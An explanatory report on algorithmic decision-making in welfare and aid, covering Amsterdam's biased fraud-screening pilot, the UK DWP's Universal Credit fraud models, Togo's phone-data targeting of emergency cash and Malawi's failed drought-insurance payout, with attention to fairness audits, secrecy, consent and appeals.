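To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones among the cases labelled investigation-worthy, and did the reverse among the remaining cases. This weakened the link the model had learned between non-Western applicants' circumstances and suspicion.

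After retraining, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal, and internal tests found the model 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. However, the gap in false discovery rates grew, as did the gap between how often the model wrongly flagged full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not looked at parents in its bias analysis, and it did not try to correct the bias against men.

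The pilot began in spring or summer 2023 (the city's register and Lighthouse Reports give different months) and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better than they were at finding applications that deserved investigation. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The caseworkers' decisions had shown the same pattern, but nobody has explained why the model's did too.

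Lighthouse Reports suggest a likelier explanation for the excess of flags: the cut-off was too low for a population with fewer problem cases than the training data, and the city could have raised it. The change in bias is harder to interpret, partly because the pilot was small. For example, if half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 men, a 22 per cent gap would mean that it wrongly flagged about 98 women, and a difference of 18 people could easily arise by chance. The team wanted around 12 more months of testing, which would have helped to show whether the change was due to chance but would also have exposed more applicants to a model that might be discriminating against them.

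Accounts also differ on how the pilot compared the model with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing the same applications at the same time. Lighthouse Reports states that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer make that comparison. If so, the model's accuracy was judged against caseworkers' earlier performance with different applicants.

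Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that reweighting could balance the overall totals and still leave particular combinations of people worse off, such as migrant women. Such effects are very hard to detect in small samples. Five yes-or-no characteristics produce 32 combinations, so the pilot would have had an average of only 50 applications per combination. Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, argues more generally that discrimination can really be established only after it has happened.

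### The decision to stop

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was ending the pilot. He later said that he would have found it hard to justify a model with enormous bias, and that some parties would rightly have criticised him. The councillors had not authorised the model, but he ended the pilot partly because he would have had to answer to them. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

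The city then went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. Stopping the model protected applicants from an untrustworthy system but did nothing about the caseworkers' bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the return to caseworkers "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias but repeatedly postponed it. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said that recipients had always known the old process was discriminatory.

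Outsiders know this because Amsterdam released its code and documents as soon as the journalists asked for them. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them on the real data and returned only totals for each group. The journalists had to trust these figures, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results. Even so, the tests revealed the effect on parents that the city's audit had missed.

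### Advance payments of Universal Credit

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment may request an advance, which they later repay. Trendall (2026) explains in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that applicants once had to attend a meeting first. After the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) allowed online applications, the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits central government for Parliament, reported 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in about 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million. DWP introduced several controls, including a model that has scored requests since 2021. Staff decide whether to pay those it rates as high risk.

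DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the department's own fairness assessment, describes some sensible precautions. Staff do not see the risk rating and are not told that the model made the referral. They also receive a random sample of low-risk requests, which discourages them from assuming that every case is suspicious and helps the department estimate how much fraud the model misses. When staff approve a high-risk request, the median delay is one day.

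The assessment covers April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how likely the model was to refer people in different groups, and how likely those referrals were to be correct. A referral counts as correct if staff then refused the advance. In the table, 1 means no difference from the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
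| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP treats a result as good if both figures move in the same direction, so it counts the extra referrals of young people as acceptable because more of them turn out to be correct. The department acknowledged a problem with the results for claimants over 45 and non-UK nationals, and said it would retrain the model. It nevertheless concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination and kept the model running.

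The UK model would have looked worse under Amsterdam's measure. Referrals of non-UK nationals were correct about as often as those of UK nationals, so the proportion of non-UK nationals wrongly referred was also about 2.3 times as high. For people aged 55 to 65, the ratio must be above 2.8, since the model referred them more often and was wrong more often when it did. The ratio between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants that Amsterdam felt obliged to correct was 1.3. However, the one-day delay in the UK is usually much less serious than Amsterdam's investigation of someone's finances and home.

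DWP's test also tolerates large disparities. The model referred couples almost as often as single people, but referrals of couples were correct less than a quarter as often. The department called this a good outcome because both ratios of couples to single people were below 1. As in Amsterdam, the audit relies on officials' judgement, so if an employee wrongly refuses an advance, the analysis counts the referral as a success.

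Age was the only characteristic protected by equality law that DWP could test. Too few of the people referred had answered its optional equality questions, so it could not measure disparities by race, sex or disability. Trendall quotes Amnesty International's objection that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". DWP could collect this information in a separate survey of a sample of applicants, which would probably be better than continuing without it.

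DWP reports that the model is about three times better than random selection at finding fraud. Most referrals may still be mistaken. If 3 per cent of all requests were fraudulent, about 9 per cent of the referred ones would be. The permanent secretary, DWP's most senior official, told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 refusals. By comparison, the department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25 alone. It has not said what the model cost, and it credits its other controls with preventing much more fraud.

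### The National Audit Office and Parliament

DWP volunteered little of this. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, made many freedom-of-information requests about automated fraud detection, but the department refused to answer them in detail. According to the Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments*, an NAO report in July 2022 was the first confirmation that DWP was using machine learning for this purpose. The NAO had access to the information because it audits the department's accounts. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* covers a later NAO report on four further pilots, which looked for undeclared partners, self-employment, savings and housing problems.

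The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines government spending, then asked DWP to report every year on how its data analysis affected vulnerable claimants and groups protected by equality law. DWP wrote that its fairness analysis raised no immediate concerns, but it did not publish the results. Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* criticises this response.

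The charity eventually obtained an 11-page analysis through freedom of information. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that the committee later concluded DWP had not done enough to understand the impact of machine learning. DWP promised to publish its analyses of bias, and the 2025 assessment followed. In July 2026, DWP sent the committee an assessment of the model's effectiveness.

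MPs used the NAO's findings to press DWP for more, an example of what Bovens calls diagonal accountability. The process took years but produced published figures for each group.

Public auditors also create pressure in the opposite direction. The Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers as public trust at stake* notes that DWP overpaid £9.5 billion in 2024–25, and that the auditor has qualified its accounts, meaning it could not fully approve them, for 37 years in a row because of fraud and error. This gives the department a strong reason to look for inclusion errors.

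People who receive too little are easier to overlook. The committee put underpayments caused by officials' mistakes at £1.2 billion. It reported that claimants missed out on about £3.7 billion more because they had not told DWP about changes such as a worsening disability. It also found that DWP's work on the causes of error had concentrated on claimants' mistakes, although the department has more control over its own. For Amsterdam, De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

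### The argument over secrecy

DWP argues that publishing details of its models would help criminals. It declined to release trial results for the advances model for this reason, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*. The danger is real, because a gang making hundreds of false claims would use more addresses if it learned that several requests from one address raised the risk score. Honest applicants have less to gain from the same information because they do not plan their circumstances around a model.

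Campaigners reply that nobody can challenge criteria they cannot see. A claimant who does not know that an old address raised her score cannot point out that the address belongs to someone else. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* argues that without transparency and independent scrutiny, biases stay hidden and continue to harm vulnerable people. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* adds that the department went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret.

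The argument that disclosure helps fraudsters is strongest for exact inputs and cut-offs, and much weaker for results. Knowing that the model refers non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals would hardly help a fraudster. DWP published that figure in 2025 and continued to use the model, so its earlier refusal to release any results was probably too broad. Amsterdam went further by disclosing its inputs and code, but its pilot was too short to show whether fraudsters would have exploited them.

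The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) withholds information in 17 fields of its entry in the British government's register of algorithms, including how much data the model uses and which outside organisations share it. The department relies on an exemption in freedom-of-information law for material whose release could hamper crime prevention. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project points out that people who are refused a document under that law can complain to a regulator, but nobody can challenge a gap in the register in an equivalent way.

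An independent body can inspect secret material on the public's behalf, but it needs to see a model's results for each group as well as its list of inputs. The IMA (2026), a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked into concerns about the advances model, including whether it used nationality or ethnic origin as a risk factor. DWP agreed to discuss classified information with the IMA, which could not publish the details. But even an assurance that a model ignores nationality would not rule out bias. Smart Check did not use nationality, and its first version was still almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people of non-Western nationality.

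### A model for choosing Universal Credit reviews

DWP is now testing machine learning in a much larger programme. Since 2022 its staff have carried out Targeted Case Reviews, which check whether existing Universal Credit payments are correct. PublicTechnology's *DWP to extend benefit error review regime* (2025) reports that the government has extended the programme to 2031. A review can find that someone receives too much or too little. Tomlinson, Kasoulide and colleagues point out in *Targeted Case Reviews* (2023) that failing to respond is enough to trigger a referral on suspicion of fraud, and officials in the Australian scheme also drew conclusions when people did not respond.

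IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported in 2026 that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing a model to help choose which claims to review. Staff would still make every decision, and some of the criteria would remain confidential. Dame Sarah Healey, the permanent secretary, said that existing equality safeguards would apply and that DWP would consider alternatives if the model performed badly.

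The article also reports a finding by the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group at York Law School, that only 21 per cent of reviews identify a payment error. At that rate, the 2 million reviews that Tomlinson and colleagues expected would find errors in 420,000 cases and nothing to correct in the other 1.58 million. The law school's researchers have also interviewed 22 claimants about their experience. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) describes this work as the first empirical study of the scheme.

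DWP replies that the reviews have already saved £1.7 billion. Both figures can be correct, since a minority of reviews may uncover large overpayments. But the savings include future overpayments that DWP believes it has prevented, so they depend on how long it assumes each error would have continued. A good model could help claimants as well as taxpayers by reducing the number of fruitless reviews. To test this, DWP would need to compare how many reviews are fruitless when cases are selected by the model, by the existing method and at random.

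In October 2026 an opposition MP, Ben Spencer, asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many referrals were upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. The department replied that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and it gave no rates (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The word "directly" matters because, in the advances system, an employee is involved before any refusal, and a case review is not formally a fraud investigation. A claimant whom the new model selects could still be suspected of fraud if she missed the department's messages.

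Outsiders have struggled to learn how the reviews select people. In *‘There will always be a human intervention’*, an online discussion among welfare advisers, one contributor describes two of DWP's data protection assessments for the programme. DWP had blacked out a section of one assessment, and had left only the sentence quoted in the discussion's title visible in the same section of the other. The promise of human intervention is worthwhile, but an official who reviews a claim can correct only what happens after the selection, and cannot see whether the model repeatedly selects too many people of one age or nationality.

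### Public registers and the EU AI Act

Governments often respond to criticism of this kind by publishing a list of their systems. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a study which found that people can use Canada's federal AI register to look up which systems the government runs, but not to challenge a decision or have it corrected. Entries in the Dutch register can also keep claims that the evidence no longer supports. Amsterdam last changed its Smart Check entry in September 2025 and marked the system as out of use. The entry still describes the model as fairer and more effective than the caseworkers, and does not mention the results of the pilot.

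The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to judge eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Developers of such systems must manage risks, examine the training data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. A public authority must assess the effects on fundamental rights before it first uses the system, register that use, and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. Anyone significantly affected by a decision has a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in it.

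A model that only selects applications for investigation is a borderline case for this category. A city might argue that the model only does preparatory work for a human assessment, which can qualify for an exemption, but the exemption does not cover systems that profile individuals, as Smart Check did. The Act does not say which measure of fairness an authority must use. Amsterdam had already carried out impact assessments, bias tests and human checks, so the new duties might have changed little about Smart Check's design. The right to an explanation would have added more, because applicants themselves hold it.

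These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until December 2027. The Act as passed also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

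## Choosing who gets emergency cash from phone data in Togo

Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people, used a statistical model to choose whom to pay, rather than whom to check as Amsterdam and Britain's DWP did. In 2020 and 2021, its government sent emergency cash to rural residents whom the model had identified as poor from their phone use.

The programme is called Novissi, which means solidarity in Ewé, a local language. *Novissi Togo* (Lawson, Koudeka and colleagues, 2023), a joint account by the government and the World Bank, explains that officials designed the programme in ten days and opened it on 8 April 2020, a month after Togo's first Covid-19 case. At first Novissi paid informal workers, such as hairdressers and drivers, who had lost income in the lockdown around the capital, Lomé. The government identified them from its voter register, which recorded each voter's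 home area and occupation.

Occupation was a poor guide to poverty in the countryside, where so many people farm. Togo had no register of household incomes, its last census, in 2011, had not covered wealth, and the pandemic ruled out door-to-door surveys. GiveDirectly, an American cash-transfer charity, agreed to fund a rural expansion. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data to Target Emergency Cash Transfers*, there was enough money for about 57,000 of the 580,000 citizens in the 100 poorest cantons, the country's smallest administrative districts. The government therefore needed a way to identify the poorest residents of these cantons without visiting them.

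### From satellite images to a payment

The first step was to map wealth across Togo. An existing model had estimated the wealth of every 2.4-kilometre square from satellite images, which show signs of living standards, such as roofs and roads. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues averaged these estimates within each of the 397 cantons, giving more weight to squares with more people (*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, *Nature*, 2022). The programme started in the 100 poorest cantons and later added the next 100.

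To choose people within those cantons, the researchers needed a sample whose poverty they could measure. In September 2020 Togo's statistics institute phoned subscribers who appeared to live there. About 35 per cent of the numbers led to a full interview, which gave 8,915 usable responses. A 40-minute call is too short to list everything a household consumes, so the interviewers asked about possessions and family, and the researchers used the answers to estimate daily consumption with a formula that development agencies call a proxy means test. The formula came from an earlier survey in people's homes and explained about 48 per cent of the variation in consumption. The phone model was therefore trained to predict estimates of poverty that themselves contained errors.

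Togo's two phone companies supplied records for March to September 2020 showing who called or texted whom, when, and through which tower, along with mobile data use and mobile money transfers, but not the content of calls or texts. The researchers calculated about a thousand features for each subscriber, such as how many people they contacted, how much they called at night and how far they travelled. They trained a model by gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The model's estimates had a correlation of 0.41 with the formula's, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Location features alone reached 0.35, so much of the model's accuracy came from where people made their calls.

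The cut-off was an estimated US$1.25 a day. Applicants dialled a short code from any basic phone, entered their name and voter number, and agreed to the use of their data. If an applicant's voter card came from an eligible canton and their SIM card was on the list of those below the cut-off, the first payment went straight to their mobile money account. In the first round, women received about US$15.50 a month and men US$13, for five months, according to J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials. The method was fast. The rural phase opened on 2 November, and The Star's *Charity uses mobile phone data to identify aid recipients in Togo* (2020) reported six weeks later that 30,000 people had been paid. By August 2021, 138,531 people had been paid.

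### What the error rates mean in people

Aiken and colleagues both designed the method and evaluated it. The budget could cover 29 per cent of registrants, so they simulated how many of the poorest 29 per cent of people each method would find. One test used the phone survey and covered the area of the actual programme. The other modelled a hypothetical national programme using 4,171 households from the earlier home survey, for which the researchers had both phone records and a direct measure of consumption.

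| Method | Exclusion error, rural programme | Exclusion error, imagined national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone model | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) first | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons first | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Index of possessions | 70% | 46% |
| Proxy means test | No data | 37% |
| Lottery | 70% | 71% |

The study's headline results are that the phone model's exclusion error was, in relative terms, 4 to 21 per cent lower than that of the geographic options the government was considering, and 9 to 35 per cent higher than that of methods that need a full social register. The 21 per cent figure comes from the rural test, where the error was 53 per cent rather than 67, and the 4 per cent figure comes from the national test, where it was 50 per cent rather than 52.

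In a group of 10,000 phone owners in the eligible cantons, the poorest 29 per cent would be 2,900 people. If the budget covered 2,900 payments, a lottery would reach about 870 of them, paying the poorest cantons first would reach 957, and the phone model would reach 1,363. The phone model would miss 1,537 of the poorest people, 21 per cent fewer than the 1,943 missed by paying the poorest cantons first. That gain is worth having, but the model would still miss more than half of the poorest people.

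The remaining 1,537 payments would go to people outside the poorest group. This mistake is less serious than it sounds, because about three-quarters of the people in the phone survey lived on less than US$1.90 a day by the formula's estimate.

In the national test, a proxy means test of everyone would miss 1,073 people out of 2,900 and the phone model 1,450, or 35 per cent more. Togo could not have run a proxy means test of everyone in 2020. The comparison also favours the proxy means test, since the researchers built and checked it on the same survey, and such formulas grow less accurate with age. The rural test favoured the phone model, because the researchers judged every method against the formula they had trained the model to predict. To check this, they repeated the national test with the formula as the standard, and the phone model improved little relative to the other methods.

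The phone model also becomes less accurate over time. When the model and the records were about 18 months old, the share of payments that went to the poorest group fell by 10 to 14 per cent, which would cancel most of the gain over choosing recipients by where they live.

The government could have avoided choosing recipients by dividing the US$4 million equally among all 154,238 registrants, giving each US$26. Aiken and colleagues calculated that larger payments to fewer people would do more good, on the usual assumption that an extra dollar matters more to someone poorer. Their calculation counts only consumption, so it leaves out any resentment among neighbours whom the model treated differently.

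### People the model could not see

The 53 per cent figure covers only people with phones. In the 2018–19 home survey, 71 per cent of rural men owned one but only 33 per cent of rural women. Someone without a phone could put her own SIM card into a relative's, and 52 per cent of rural recipients were women, so sharing phones probably helped women get the cash. But Lawson and colleagues cite an estimate that people also shared 22 per cent of SIM cards. The model scored SIM cards, so a woman who used her brother's card would have had his calls counted as hers, and only one of them could have registered it.

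The model also could not score SIM cards with no outgoing calls or texts between March and September, which accounted for 27 per cent of registrations in November and December. Some applicants had probably bought a new card in order to apply.

Most people dropped out before the model could affect them. About 40 per cent of voters in the eligible cantons tried to register, and 72 per cent of those who tried succeeded, after four attempts on average. The model identified 61 per cent of the poor people who registered. Multiplying these rates gives about 18 recipients for every 100 poor people with a phone and a voter card. The estimate is rough because the rates come from different data, but it suggests that even a perfect model would have left out most of the poor.

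Aiken and colleagues tested the model's fairness by gender, ethnicity, religion, age, disability, marital status and number of children. They compared people's ranks in the model with their ranks by measured consumption, to see whether it consistently ranked any group as richer than it was. They also compared the share of each group that the model would select for payment with the share that was poor. They found no systematic disadvantage for women or for any ethnic or religious group, although small differences remained, and the geographic methods produced larger gaps. However, these tests used heads of households with phones, so they could not capture the 38-point gap in phone ownership between rural men and women, much as Amsterdam's audit missed the effect on parents.

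### Consent after the score

Applicants agreed to the use of their personal data when they registered, but by then the researchers had already scored every subscriber on both networks, using records from 5.83 million SIM cards. The researchers did ask people in the phone survey for permission before matching their answers to their records. In the doctoral dissertation *Targeting Social Protection Programs with Machine Learning and Digital Data*, Aiken (2024) suggests calculating scores only after people agree, or deleting the data of those who refuse. The first rule would have kept nearly all subscribers from being scored, because the 176,517 people who completed registration in the first round had about 3 per cent of those SIM cards. It might have delayed payments a little. Even under that rule, an applicant who objected to the use of her records would have had to give up the money.

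The researchers replaced phone numbers with codes, and neither the government nor GiveDirectly received the call records. These protections mattered less to some villagers than they do to privacy experts. For *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024), Kahn, Pere and colleagues interviewed 32 people in rural Togo about privacy. They mainly feared that a neighbour or spouse would learn about their money, which could bring shame, envy or demands for a loan. Most thought the government was too distant to do such harm, though one man said that a person with a phone has "nowhere to hide". Some interviewees at first believed that the study team was part of Novissi, which may have made them speak more favourably about the state.

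Few of them could have given informed consent through a short phone menu. In early interviews, people struggled with questions about phone records because they did not know what the companies stored. Some thought the records included the content of calls. GiveDirectly had similar trouble in Malawi and Kenya, where it interviewed 67 recipients in 2024. Most needed several long explanations of how phone use can indicate poverty.

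A story about two phone users, John and Mary, worked better. John buys little airtime and rarely uses his phone, while Mary often makes long calls to people in other cities, so the charity may decide that John is poorer. Under its new script, GiveDirectly then asks for permission to see six months of phone records. Anyone who refuses, or has no phone, can still qualify through a household visit. This gives people a real option to refuse, which Togo's applicants did not have.

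### A score that officials could not look up

A refused applicant in Togo received a text message saying that she was not eligible at this time. She could call a free complaints line, and the government kept her registration in case the criteria changed. Staff on the line could deal with a missing payment, but a wrong score was harder to correct. Under a rule protecting applicants' privacy, the researchers had given the government only a list of SIM cards below the cut-off. The officials who had to answer for her refusal could see that her SIM card was not on the list, but not what the model had estimated or why.

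Bovens's problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible when many parties contribute to a decision, is severe here. A ministry ran the programme, an American charity paid for it, researchers in California calculated the scores and two companies owned the phone records.

When Kahn and colleagues described a government using phone data to find the poor, 10 of the 13 villagers they asked pointed out ways the data could mislead. One woman said that the money in someone's mobile account may belong to another person. Buhle Sibya raised much the same objection to South Africa's bank check after the program counted money for her mother's burial as income.

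An appeal would need evidence about the household, because the phone records may be accurate. The obvious way to get it is to repeat the interview that the researchers used to train the model. If 20,000 refused applicants appealed, 40 interviewers could call them all in just over eight weeks. Applicants would have a reason to understate what they own, so staff would need to visit a sample of them. Aiken writes that such programmes need additional mechanisms for appeals and a way to enrol people by hand.

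### Publishing the formula

Publishing the formula would let outsiders check it, but it could also show people how to qualify. The simplest phone rule in the *Nature* study pays those who spend least on calls and texts. If the limit were 1,000 francs a month, a shopkeeper who usually spends 1,500 could make fewer calls and take a payment meant for someone poorer. Poor people just above the limit might give up calls they need. As more people learned the rule, low spending would become a weaker sign of poverty.

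The full model is harder to manipulate because no single habit decides the result, and someone who wanted to change her location features would have to make her calls from somewhere else. Aiken expects this complexity to limit manipulation. But it also means that publishing the model would tell a refused applicant little about her own case, because it contains dozens of decision trees and a thousand features. The spending rule, which anyone could understand, missed 68 per cent of the poorest people and was hardly better than a lottery. Togo could have had a rule that people understood or one that was fairly accurate, and secrecy had little to do with that trade-off.

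A government could publish its formula with less risk of manipulation by waiting until the period covered by the phone records has ended. The records for Novissi's first rural round ended in September 2020 and registration opened in November, so nobody who read the formula in November could have changed the calls they made in June. GiveDirectly's story about John and Mary is also fairly safe, because it relies on records that already exist.

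This protection weakens when a programme repeats, since people can prepare for the next round. Aiken thinks Novissi left little scope for manipulation because it was a one-off, and suggests that a continuing programme might need machine-learning methods designed to withstand manipulation. Some tricks would work without knowledge of the formula. Phones with several SIM cards are common in Togo, and a better-off applicant might look poor if she registered a SIM card she seldom used. GiveDirectly, like the DWP, withholds some details to limit fraud.

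### Afghanistan and Bangladesh

Aiken's dissertation also tests the method in two other countries. In Afghanistan, a government programme had already chosen "ultra-poor" households by combining village rankings with a check of six criteria, such as having no adult man with an income. Aiken and her co-researchers tested whether phone records could identify the same households, using a sample of 535 that had agreed to share their records. The phone records did nearly as well as survey data on possessions or consumption, and all three together did better than any one alone.

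The result depended heavily on how the researchers classified households without phones, which made up 28 per cent of the ultra-poor in the wider survey. The method remained accurate if they counted every such household as ultra-poor, but performed badly if they treated those households as ineligible. An agency that can pay in cash could use the first rule, but Novissi paid only through mobile money.

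In Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, phone records were better than community members at identifying the households with the lowest consumption, though communities may judge poverty by something other than consumption. A proxy means test was more accurate than either. J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data to improve the speed* concludes from this research that surveys suit small programmes and phone records suit large ones, because using phone records to score one more person costs almost nothing.

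Across the programmes that Aiken reviewed, a proxy means test survey typically cost about US$4 per household. Surveying all 154,238 registrants would have used about 15 per cent of the US$4 million budget, leaving money for fewer payments. To reach as many poor people as the phone model, the survey would have had to identify them about 18 per cent more often. It did so 26 per cent more often in the national evaluation, so it would still have reached slightly more of them. But surveying ten times as many registrants would have cost more than the whole budget.

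### The effects of the money, and use up to 2026

A randomised trial of the rural payments compared people who received them on time with a group of 21,410 who received nothing during the trial. From June 2021 the second group got the same total as a lump sum, and J-PAL notes that nobody had told them beforehand. Surveys in May 2021 found that the payments had improved recipients' food security, mental health and view of their own economic position. The trial is good evidence that the cash helped, but it does not test whether the model chose the right people.

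The trial made the comparison group wait through months of a pandemic for money they did not know was coming. Telling them might have led some to borrow against it, which would have spoiled the comparison. But a complaints line could not help them, because they did not know they had anything to complain about.

The researchers also tried to detect the effects of the cash from phone records alone, and failed. Aiken found that the records could predict possessions but were of little use for predicting food security or mental health. J-PAL describes a 2026 study of four countries with a similar result. This is a problem for emergency aid, which is often meant for people whose circumstances have suddenly worsened, because a family that has just lost its income may still use its phone like a family with savings. An agency also cannot use the records to check whether its payments worked, so it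 still has to ask recipients.

Other programmes have adopted parts of the method. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, officials used phone locations to decide who was eligible for emergency cash in Kinshasa. In Nigeria, an agency used detailed poverty maps to choose areas for payments to a million people. GiveDirectly has used phone data to choose 22,000 households near the Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh.

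Its 2025 pilot in Mzuzu, Malawi, paid 12,800 households in the months before the harvest, when food runs short. According to J-PAL, digital targeting cut delivery time from nine months to three and a half, and operating costs by 40 per cent. Getting aid five and a half months sooner may matter more to hungry families than a few points of targeting accuracy. But J-PAL gives no exclusion error for Mzuzu, so it is unclear how many of the city's poorest households the system missed.

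## The drought model that did not pay Malawi

Togo's model used phone records to select individual people, but a model can also determine whether a whole country gets money after a drought. In 2016, the model Malawi relied on estimated that drought had affected about 20,000 people, while the government counted 6.5 million who needed food.

Malawi had bought parametric insurance, in which the insurer and policyholder agree beforehand on a model, its data and a threshold for losses. If the model's estimate of losses crosses the threshold, the insurer pays a sum set by a formula, without first inspecting the damage as it would under an ordinary policy. This should save months, and it gives the policyholder no reason to exaggerate its losses.

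The drawback is basis risk, the gap between the model's output and what happened. *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a report for the charity ActionAid, describes an earlier four-year scheme in Malawi that used a national average of drought. The scheme never paid, because whenever one region was dry, enough rain fell elsewhere to keep the average from triggering a payout.

Some droughts go unpaid for reasons other than basis risk. e-Pact's *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity (ARC)* (2017), which the British government funded, describes how Kenya paid $9 million a year for two years and received nothing. The model had detected Kenya's local droughts, but they were too small to reach the payout threshold the country had chosen. Kenya then dropped its cover, just before a drought that would have triggered a payment.

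### Malawi's policy

African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency founded in 2012, sells this insurance to governments through an affiliated company. The insured governments are members of the company, as are Britain and Germany, which supplied its capital. Malawi paid a premium of $4.7 million for the 2015–16 growing season.

The insurer's model, Africa RiskView, uses satellite data to estimate rainfall in each ten-day period and compares it with the water needs of a reference crop, which in Malawi was maize. Where the crop had done worse than the median of the previous five seasons, the model estimated how many people would need help and how much that help would cost. The policy would pay Malawi if the cost exceeded $58.58 million, the amount needed to help about 1.39 million people. Reeves calculates that it paid about 27 cents for each dollar above that threshold, up to $30 million.

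A working group of Malawian officials and experts adjusted the model to local conditions with the insurer's help. Some members later told e-Pact that they had found only a 60 per cent correlation between the satellite data and weather station readings, and would have advised waiting to buy a policy. Others replied that the group had reached a consensus, and that these members were trying to escape blame.

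### A payment eight months late

The rains came late that season, with long dry spells and unusual heat. At mid-season the model's estimate of the number of people affected was 2 million or 4 million (e-Pact gives both figures), and either would have triggered a payment. After several weeks of heavy rain the estimate fell to 20,594, all in two central districts, although the south was worst hit. At about $42 a person, the modelled cost was less than $1 million.

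| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2016 | Malawi's president declares an emergency; officials refuse to sign the model's end-of-season report |
| May 2016 | The government's assessment committee, working with UN agencies, counts 6.5 million people in need; Malawi's plan had expected an insurance payment by now |
| May to September 2016 | A researcher from a Malawian university surveys farmers, first in five districts and then nationally |
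| August 2016 | Latest planned start of food distribution |
| 14 November 2016 | The insurer announces a payment of about $8.1 million |
| January 2017 | Malawi receives the money |

The survey found that farmers had increasingly planted maize that ripens in about 90 days, but the model assumed varieties that take 120 to 140 days. If a farmer plants on 1 December, 90-day maize is ready around the end of February, while 130-day maize is still growing in early April. Heavy rain in March can therefore improve the modelled harvest but comes too late to help the maize in the field. When the insurer corrected the growing period, the estimate rose to 2 million people.

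E-Pact's evaluators concluded that the wrong maize variety was probably a significant cause of the failure, but could not confirm that it was the only one. They noted that the survey found low yields for both kinds of maize, and that 53 per cent of farmers said high temperatures had made the dry spells worse. The model did not account for the season's actual temperatures.

Even the corrected estimate was far below 6.5 million. At $42 a person, helping 6.5 million people would have cost about $273 million, enough to trigger the maximum payment of $30 million. But the policy covered only the effects of that season's drought, and some people were hungry because of earlier floods and drought or high food prices. The model left those causes out, so the policy was least useful to people whom earlier disasters had weakened.

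The $8.1 million was more than the premium but only 2 per cent of the $395 million that the government and the UN estimated the response would cost. Malawi planned to spend $2.4 million on cash transfers, $2.6 million on pulses and the remaining $3.1 million on refilling its grain reserves. The expected payment may have helped the government get other funding sooner, though the evaluators had not yet confirmed this.

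### Why the challenge succeeded

Malawi's government had advantages that a refused welfare applicant lacks. Its officials had worked on the model and followed its reports all season, and they had a rival count to compare with the final one. Malawi was also a member of the insurance company and a customer that might leave. Newspapers and campaigners took up the case around May 2016. Reeves's sources told him that the World Bank had pressed the insurer to pay in order to protect the reputation of climate insurance.

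It also mattered that the review used new evidence. According to a press release from African Risk Capacity (2016), the insurer first checked the model with its original settings and found that it had performed properly. The farm survey added a fact that was missing from the model. Without it, the review would have resembled South Africa's grant appeals, in which the tribunal sees only the data behind the original refusal.

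Malawi seems to have had no contractual right to this correction. The agreed terms included the type of maize, and no payment was due under them. The insurer confirmed to Reeves that it had no set process for reviewing a payout decision. A senior Malawian official told him that the insurer's staff had refused to reconsider, so the government had to take its case to the board.

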